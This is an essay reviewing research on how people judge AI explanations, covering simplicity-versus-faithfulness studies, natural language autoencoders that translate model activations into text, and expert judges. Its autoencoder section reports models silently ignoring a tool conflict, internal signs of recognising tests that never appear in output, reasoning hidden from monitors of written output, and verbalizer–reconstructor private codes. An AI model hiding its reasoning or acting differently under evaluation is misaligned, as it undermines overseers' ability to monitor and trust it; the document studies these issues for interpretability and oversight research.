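In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), people compared long and short explanations that were both accurate. The explanations described the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each with an explicit plan of goals and actions. The long explanations listed every goal, belief and preference behind an action. The short ones included only what explained why the system took that action rather than a particular alternative.

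The study had 104 participants after exclusions. When asked to choose between the two versions, they preferred the short one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no reliable preference in the remaining two. Earlier in the study, each person had seen only one kind of explanation, or none. People who saw short explanations rated their quality no higher than people who saw full ones did, but trusted the systems more. Their median trust rating on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 among people who saw full explanations. In two scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation at all.

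Short explanations therefore gained some trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. They could also leave out too much. In one scenario, the short version explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, but omitted that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full version in that scenario, and Winikoff thinks the omission may be why.

*Explainable agency* (2024) found a preference for complexity. In its first study, online workers compared 18 pairs of explanations, one more abstract and the other more detailed. In 10 of the pairs, they rated the more detailed explanation higher on all five questions. But raters had to notice the extra detail. When it consisted only of background knowledge, about three quarters of them said the longer explanation gave no more information, and the ratings did not differ.

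*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) concluded instead that complexity is largely independent of satisfaction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. One of the paper's examples tells a woman that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. In the study, 206 people rated 30 such explanations for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and the analysis included 196 of those people.

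Together the seven qualities accounted for about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility (whether the person could make the change) and trust (whether the change would work) mattered most. An extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.08 for complexity. Domnich and colleagues conclude that more detail need not make an explanation less satisfying if people find it realistic and believable.

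That conclusion may be right, but the small figure for complexity is weak evidence for it, because the scale ran from −2 (too simple) through 0 (ideal) to +2 (too complex). Suppose three explanations scored −2, 0 and +2 for complexity, and 2, 5 and 2 for satisfaction. A straight line fitted to these points would be flat, giving complexity a coefficient of zero, even though satisfaction was three points lower at both extremes than at the ideal. The real ratings showed some of this pattern, with satisfied raters mostly placing complexity near 0 and dissatisfied raters choosing the extremes more often.

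These results fit Lim and Oppenheimer's proposal that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They don't show whether fewer conditions would raise a rating, because the scale recorded whether people thought the complexity was right, not how many parts an explanation had. The study also didn't measure faithfulness. Raters could believe that a bachelor's degree would change the outcome without knowing whether it would change the model's output.

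The most useful experiment would vary simplicity and faithfulness independently and ask people to rate the explanations. With the loan model, for example, each person would rate an explanation that was either short or long and either true or false. A search of the literature found no such experiment, though one may exist. Without it, the claim that raters of interpretability outputs will accept less faithfulness for more simplicity rests partly on analogy with studies like Lombrozo's, in which many people chose an explanation involving one disease over a more probable one involving two.

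### How a small preference decides which method wins

Even a modest taste for simplicity could matter if ratings decide which methods researchers adopt. Suppose two invented methods produce explanations of the same model. The thorough method scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for simplicity, and the tidy method scores 0.7 and 0.9. Raters give each a combined score in which simplicity has a weight of w:

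rating = (1 − w) × faithfulness + w × simplicity

This comes to 0.9 − 0.5w for the thorough method and 0.7 + 0.2w for the tidy method. The tidy method wins when 0.7w > 0.2, or when w is above 2/7 (about 29%).

| Weight on simplicity | Thorough method | Tidy method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 29% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Raters who give simplicity a weight of 40% still care more about faithfulness, but they choose the less faithful method because its advantage in simplicity (0.5) is larger than its disadvantage in faithfulness (0.2).

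The example generously assumes that raters can see how faithful each method is. If they can't, the rest of the weight goes to plausibility, and if the two methods sound equally plausible, the tidy one wins whenever w is above zero. The results from Baer and colleagues fall between these cases, since their participants noticed part of the difference in correctness. Nobody has measured w for interpretability outputs, but the mixed results on length suggest that it varies with the task and could even be negative when people want more detail.

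### Overfitting to human judges

The example covers a single contest, but fields run many, and each new method builds on earlier winners. Herman (2017) argued in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that this process could gradually make explanations less faithful to the models they describe. The paper sets out a position and reports no experiment.

Herman distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy makes the explanation match the model as closely as its format allows. If the format is a decision tree with at most ten levels, the explanation is the ten-level tree that best reproduces the model's outputs. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the reader, for instance by using fewer levels or staying close to what the reader already believes. Herman calls any simplification for the reader's benefit persuasive,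 without implying bad intentions, and accepts that people need such simplification.

Judging both kinds by people's reactions creates a problem. Human judges may all share certain biases, possibly including a preference for explanations with few causes. As researchers try different methods and keep those that score well, the methods come to fit these biases along with the models they explain. This is similar to overfitting in statistics, where a model learns the quirks of its data as well as the real pattern. Testing on more people wouldn't remove the problem, because the new judges would share the biases.

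Herman expects publication to make this worse. Methods with top scores get published, and other researchers copy them, often without knowing which of their properties earned the score. Suppose the tidy method beats the thorough one and becomes the standard. The next team might find a change that lowers faithfulness by 0.05 and raises simplicity by 0.10. If simplicity has a weight of 40%, the rating loses 0.03 (0.6 × 0.05) and gains 0.04 (0.4 × 0.10), for a net rise of 0.01. Each loss of faithfulness looks small, but four such changes would lower it from 0.7 to 0.5 if there were still room to simplify.

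Machine translation also relies on human judges, but Herman thinks their biases do less harm there because the aim is to match what people would produce. An explanation of a model also has to be faithful to the model.

It is unclear how far this has happened. Herman offers no data, and formal ratings may have had less influence than the argument assumes. Baer and colleagues note that most machine learning researchers evaluate explanations with computed scores and rarely run user studies. A 2021 review cited by Domnich and colleagues found that about 21% of studies on counterfactual explanations included some human evaluation. But researchers and reviewers also look at example outputs and decide whether they make sense, and their impressions could favor tidy explanations even when nobody records a rating.

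### Building the faithful explanation first

Herman's main proposal is to separate making an explanation faithful from making it readable. Researchers would first build the most faithful explanation that a format allows, without trying to keep it short, and evaluate it without human judges. They would simplify it for readers only after that evaluation. In Herman's example, researchers build a decision tree 40 levels deep, which nobody could follow, and then cut it to 10 levels.

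Starting with the more faithful explanation and then simplifying it lets researchers measure what the simplification loses. In the loan example, a team that cut explanation B (low income or a recent move) down to explanation A (low income only) would know that the cut lowered agreement with the model from 100% to 90%, and which 100 applicants it left out. A team that went straight to A because readers liked it would know neither. Researchers would also no longer compare the thorough and tidy methods on one combined score. They could choose the more faithful method first and then ask readers how much of its output they could take in.

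The proposal depends on a good test of faithfulness, and every available test is a proxy. Choosing a decision tree is already a concession to readers, which is why Herman calls an explanation descriptive only relative to its format. Someone also has to decide how much to cut from the explanation. If that decision is based on reader satisfaction, the bias toward simplicity returns, although the resulting loss of faithfulness is now visible.

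Herman also suggests writing human preferences into the formula that a method optimizes. One candidate is a penalty for contradicting the reader:

penalty = C × Σ (reader's expected output − explanation's output)²

The sum runs over the inputs, and C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly readers trust their own judgment over the explanation. Setting C to 0 would remove the penalty, so anyone could see how much an explanation had been adjusted to suit its readers. But Herman concedes that any bias missing from the formula would continue undetected, and that recording what readers know and expect is expensive.

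*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) responds to Lombrozo's finding by asking whether an explanation system should exploit people's limitations or protect people from them. It recommends interactive explanations, which start with a simple account and let readers ask for more until they are satisfied. Someone who starts with explanation A could then reach B, but a reader who finds A satisfying may not ask for more.

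## Fluent text descriptions of a model's internal activity

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal state in English, so readers can understand its output without learning to read heatmaps or circuits. Anthropic announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Readers might easily treat these descriptions as the model's own account of itself. The studies in this section tested real NLAs, mostly with automated judges, so they provide direct evidence of the descriptions' accuracy but not of how people read them.

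### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study.

1. The researchers run some text through the original model and record the activation at one layer and position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe the activation. The activation itself takes the place of one word in the prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
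3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

Training tries to bring the estimate ĥ close to the real activation h. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

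Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always predicted the average, regardless of the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If predicting the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by having its estimates corrected. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that lead to good reconstructions. Training doesn't check whether a description is true. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no known correct description to compare it with.

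### Where the readable style comes from

The loss doesn't require the description to be in English, or even to make sense. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense, so they gave both copies initial training, called a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The FVE was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

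Claude wrote the summaries from the text without seeing the activations, so they are one model's guesses about what another model represents. They were short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the verbalizer kept this style throughout training. It did so partly because of a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start.

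Without the warm start, some early runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Readability therefore comes from the summaries and the penalty, so it is not evidence that a description is faithful.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result from Zhang and Turner, who warm-started an NLA on implausible claims. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. The standard NLA's figure had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

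The reconstructor does, however, rely on the meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. If the verbalizer had encoded hidden information in its exact wording, these changes should have destroyed it.

Two other rewrites, one that removed contradictory claims and one that cut the description to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially. Both remove information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected a loss. But a reader who likes coherence and simplicity would ask for the same changes, and they made the description a poorer guide to the activation. The quality of the writing also declined steadily during training. Human judges take no part in the reinforcement learning, so Herman's worry about methods that overfit to readers' tastes probably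 applies more to the warm start, where Claude's idea of a good summary influences the descriptions.

### Invented details and recurring themes

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false details. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims that could be checked against the text and judged each one. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens.

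The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to single details. This is sensible, but repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighboring activations are often similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. Someone also has to decide which themes matter, and a preference for a tidy story could influence that choice.

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, and they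 later found such examples.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and a circuit diagram showed the same thing. In both cases, the evidence for the NLA's hypothesis came from other sources.

### Whether training removes false claims

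Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training. Training might have been expected to reduce it, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false and unsupported claims became more common. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, one source sentence gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis,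 Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

These descriptions were still informative. A language model given only the description could identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, 79% to 86% of the time. It picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

The error rates measure agreement with the source text, not with the model's internal state. If an NLA correctly reported that a model was planning to write "rabbit", a judge could mark the claim as unsupported because the word hadn't appeared yet. This doesn't explain the three invented names for one performer, but it means the error rates of 76% to 93% are not the share of claims that are false about the model.

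Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss, which ignores some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and a description correctly narrows it to "horizontal". If all activations and estimates have length 1, the lowest average loss the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, so μ is 0 and the loss is 2. But all four directions also cancel out, so the loss would have been 2 without the description. The verbalizer gains nothing by writing "horizontal".

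Their remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the blur. If the blurred copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as right, so the word now improves the verbalizer's reward. The table compares this version with the researchers' own standard NLAs.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Writing faults per description, standard | Writing faults per description, Flow-NLA |
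|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 81% | 73% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful overall, though in two of the three models they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of their claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward favors any wording that helps predict the activation, even if it is false.

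### Choosing between a true account and a false one

An auditor needs to know whether a description is true of the activation, but training never tests this. The reconstructor only has to rebuild the activation, not distinguish a true description of it from a false one.

Denamganaï set up this choice for a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor in place of a human judge. The reconstructor turned each account into an estimated activation, and the account whose estimate was closer to the real activation was chosen. This should favor the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which no human reader could interpret.

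The true account won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Denamganaï then had another language model write alternatives that changed one, two or four claims but kept nearly all the original wording. The true account won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against these, where guessing would give 50%. When only one claim was changed, it won 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%.

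One rival description changed a user's question about trademark compliance to one about copyright compliance. False edits like this, which kept to familiar words, increased the reconstruction's error (the angle between the estimated and real activations) by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

The test could make the NLA look worse than it is, because Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's own description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model lacked support in the text. If the verbalizer's claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim leaves the judge no true account to prefer, and even a good judge would score near 50%. The experiment also covered only one NLA and at most 40 conversations, and every claim was about the conversation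 itself, so an auditor could check it by reading the conversation. The experiment did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, which nobody could check this way.

### Checking single claims against known content

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested which claims the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes made a clear difference. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. The score therefore seems to depend on the gist of a description and hardly at all on its details.

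The 2% is a lower bound because the reconstructor isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Some details, such as a specific name, may also be missing from the activation, in which case a verbalizer that writes them has to get them from somewhere else. Dingeto's probes, simple classifiers that read an activation directly, recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the gist.

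To know exactly what an activation should contain, Dingeto also trained small models on artificial stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, so the reconstruction depended on false claims. For instance, a verbalizer might write "violin" whenever a story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn that "violin" meant a lamp. Training the reconstructor separately removed most of this dependence but preserved the dependence on true claims.

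The paraphrasing tests on larger NLAs found little sign of private codes, but they may not rule out codes that rely on false claims. A paraphrase of a false claim is still false, and the reconstructor might still decode it.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. While the model trains, small classifiers also try to read chosen facts from its activations:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w × classifiers' loss

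The weight w sets how much the classifiers count. The model learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a simple probe can recover, so an auditor can later train a new probe and check a claim against it. In the artificial stories, descriptions from new NLAs gave the chosen facts almost perfectly. In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, 44% of the context words in the descriptions were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP.

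The probe was more accurate than the text descriptions. It ranked a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still ranked the claims correctly 95% of the time, compared with 51% without RECAP.

This protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance. RECAP gave the probe no advantage for other words, and an auditor looking for unexpected behavior may not know which facts to choose. RECAP also requires further training of the model, and it shows only that the model stores a fact, not that the model uses the fact.

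### Turning the rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can also test a description by changing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the rhyming couplet. They took the description at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted:

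Δ = reconstruction of edited description − reconstruction of original description

Finally, they scaled this difference and added it to the model's activation at that point in the text. With a large enough change, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

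This shows that the words in a description can correspond to changes that affect the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because adding something mouse-like to an activation might make the model write about mice whatever the activation contained before. In a more precise test, the researchers replaced the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier work had located the planning.

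In another experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They edited the description without naming the answer, changing "rewarded" to "penalized", and applied the difference at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random change. However, the model's behavior in this setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

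### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that makes two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second claim could be deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score would barely change.

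The results from Denamganaï and Dingeto fit this argument, although they concern facts in the text rather than claims about a state's purpose. The steering experiments seem to count against the argument, because if changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description makes the model behave as though even numbers were penalized, the word was not merely decorative.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word just makes the reconstructor produce a different activation. Changing the model and observing its output established what that activation does, without using the reconstruction score. They add that the edit might have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt, in which case it would not show whether the original state was a belief about rewards.

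Their reply is a sound objection to the score, but it does less damage to NLAs as tools. The reconstructor can't confirm that a claim is true, but it makes the claim easy to test. Šekrst and Geld propose routinely editing a few words of a claim about purpose to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim should be marked as unverified. If it does, researchers can apply the difference to the model and see whether the behavior changes as the claim predicts. They also want descriptions to list such claims separately from the details that identify the activation.

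The hardest cases involve states that nobody can observe independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented itself as being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, these signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The signs became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They also became more or less common, as expected, when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward or away from a representation of being tested.

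This is good evidence that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that tracked artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The descriptions present the state as a suspicion of being tested, which the experiments do not establish.

### Human readers and practical use

None of these studies measured how well people can tell a true description from a false one, though other studies may have. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as the judge, and Lek and colleagues used a language model. Two members of Fraser-Taliente's team graded 186 descriptions by hand, but only to check an automated grader that looked for references to being tested.

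The earlier experiments on ratings suggest, by analogy, that people would find this difficult. Suppose the bank's loan model were a language model and refused a well-paid applicant who had recently moved. An NLA might describe its state as "application from a recent mover; refusing because income is too low". Mentioning the move could be enough to reconstruct the state well. The stated reason is false, but it matches what people expect of a lender, and a reader might well find it the most satisfying part of the description.

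Anthropic nevertheless has a growing need for such tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its written output could miss more of that reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

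## Experts and expert panels as judges

Most raters in the experiments so far were students or online workers. Experts are an obvious alternative, but their expertise may be in the subject matter, in machine learning, or in the particular interpretability tool, and each kind helps them notice different faults.

Suppose a heatmap of a chest X-ray marks part of the left lung. A doctor can tell whether that part is diseased, but not whether the model used it. A machine learning engineer may know that models often learn shortcuts from their training data, and ask which hospitals the X-rays came from. A specialist in the heatmap tool can explain what the colors measure, and whether this kind of heatmap would look much the same if the model's weights were random, as Adebayo and colleagues found for some methods. Nobody can tell how the model reasoned from the heatmap alone, but the engineer and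 the tool specialist are more likely to know which tests to run.

Most of the studies below provide direct evidence because their participants judged explanations of AI systems. The experiments on neuroscience explanations provide evidence only by analogy.

### Knowing the subject

Subject knowledge helps people recognize a wrong answer. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) found that people unfamiliar with the numerals of Kannada, a southern Indian script, tended to accept an AI's misreadings of them as correct.

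Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether such knowledge also protects people from bad explanations. They used a short bird identification test to sort 136 people into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person then identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or the three photographs the AI treated as most similar. The AI identified six of the birds correctly, and half the explanations were incorrect.

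Non-experts named about 49% of the birds correctly when the explanations were correct. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy to 43% when given as sentences and 37% when given as photographs. Experts were more accurate than the AI, which scored 50%, even when the explanations were incorrect. The non-experts had little knowledge of their own to rely on, since they had identified fewer than one bird in ten without help.

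Correct explanations sometimes misled the experts. When an expert had named the right species and the AI then named a wrong one, a correct set of photographs showed three birds of the species the AI had named, which made the mistake look well supported. In these cases, experts kept their own answer only 29% of the time when the photographs were correct, compared with 57% when they were incorrect. Explanations written as sentences did not have this effect.

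"Correct" here means that the explanation matched the species the AI named, which is different from being faithful to the model. The software chose the photographs by comparing the AI's internal measurements of each bird, so a mixed set of species could faithfully reflect a model that doesn't distinguish those species well. The study therefore shows that experts can notice when an explanation is wrong about birds, but it doesn't test whether they can notice when it is wrong about the model.

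Other studies of experts have the same limit. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), bird experts ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling two species apart. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, medical experts judged five correct diagnoses by an Alzheimer's disease model. They accepted both the diagnosis and the reasons in 71% of responses, accepted only the diagnosis in 14%, and rejected the diagnosis in 15%. Their answers don't show whether, in the 14%, the model's reasoning was medically unsound or the explanation misreported sound reasoning.

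Experts may also favor explanations that resemble their own reasoning. Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of an AI that identifies birds, liked explanations that broke an identification into the features birders point out to one another. Such explanations are easier to check against a field guide, but the model may not use those features to identify birds.

### Clinicians and a biased model

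University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomized trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a biased model's bad reasoning and make fewer mistakes. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

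| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model, image-based explanation | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Systematically biased model, image-based explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only about 2.3 of those points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the AI.

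The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarizes a smaller study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The second increase was not statistically significant.

Jabbour explains the failure by saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. Medical training doesn't teach what a heatmap's colors represent.

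### Knowing machine learning and the tool

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The data contained common kinds of faults. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

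Each participant used one of two popular tools: one that plots the effect of each input in a model simple enough to be shown this way, or SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, and only four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

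Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the tools' real output. The others saw a version with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

The rearranged version lowered people's confidence in the model but not in the explanation. They may have noticed the ranking was odd and blamed the model. An auditor who made the same mistake would try to fix a fault the model didn't have. Few people in either group voiced suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not for use.

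Few participants understood the plots, although they had a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds of plot. Around half showed no understanding.

People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. They also had slightly less confidence in the explanations and the model. Kaur and colleagues describe this relationship as strong, but the correlations were only −.17 and −.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation. Those analyses were also exploratory. Because everyone saw some kind of explanation, the study doesn't show how much people would have trusted the model without one.

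A specialist in the tool may lack the other kinds of knowledge, and vice versa. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that shows several explanations of one model side by side, including if-then rules and scores for each input. Two visualization experts and a meteorologist used it to examine a model of weather data. The visualization experts could relate the rules to the scores, but the meteorologist found this harder. All three agreed that the interface would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but the study didn't test this with a task that had a right answer.

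In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that developers rather than users should assess an explanation's faithfulness first, as a purely technical task, and only then ask whether users understand the explanation. Like Herman's proposal to build the faithful explanation first, their approach depends on having a good test of faithfulness.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

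Experts may at least be better at ignoring irrelevant detail. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that we know. The good explanations gave a mechanism, such as people's trouble switching to another person's point of view, while the bad ones restated the finding. Some versions added the irrelevant claim that brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

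Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarize the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts all preferred the good explanations as groups. The brain information made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, and it made good explanations less satisfying to experts.

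Later studies partly support this finding. Väth and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors, the irrelevant brain information again raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But when Väth and colleagues gave one of the original examples to 887 university students in class, the brain information lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2.

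Experts in the online study were not reliably better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some gave high marks to restatements. The two most expert groups had only 84 people in total, so the study could have missed a real advantage. In another experiment that Väth and colleagues cite, experts rated good explanations about two points higher than bad ones.

These explanations were text. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2015) finds little evidence that brain images are unusually persuasive, so this research gives no particular reason to think that heatmaps persuade people just because they are pictures.

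People's prior beliefs may affect how they judge an explanation more than the neuroscience in it does. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read about an invented brain study and found that they considered it sound when its result suited their beliefs and unsound when it didn't. Subject experts hold more detailed beliefs about their field than laypeople do. If the finding extends to them, they could avoid being swayed by irrelevant detail and still be too generous to an explanation that confirms what they think.

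The training that helped in these studies matched the task. Neuroscientists recognized neuroscience that explained nothing, and Lagnado's computer science graduate students were comfortable with stated probabilities. The judge whose training best matches the task of evaluating a feature label would be someone who studies features.

### Three reviewers and 16,384 features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, recruited three people with between one and three years of experience in interpretability research. Each spent about two hours reviewing features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had written labels for each feature from passages that activate it. The reviewers saw passages from the whole range of activation, so they didn't judge a label only by the strongest examples.

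They began by comparing similar features in pairs. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Each label looked accurate individually, but one reviewer compared the passages and noticed that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state". The autoencoder had split a single pattern at an arbitrary point. Someone who used the first feature to find all such words would miss "state" and could not tell from that feature's passages alone.

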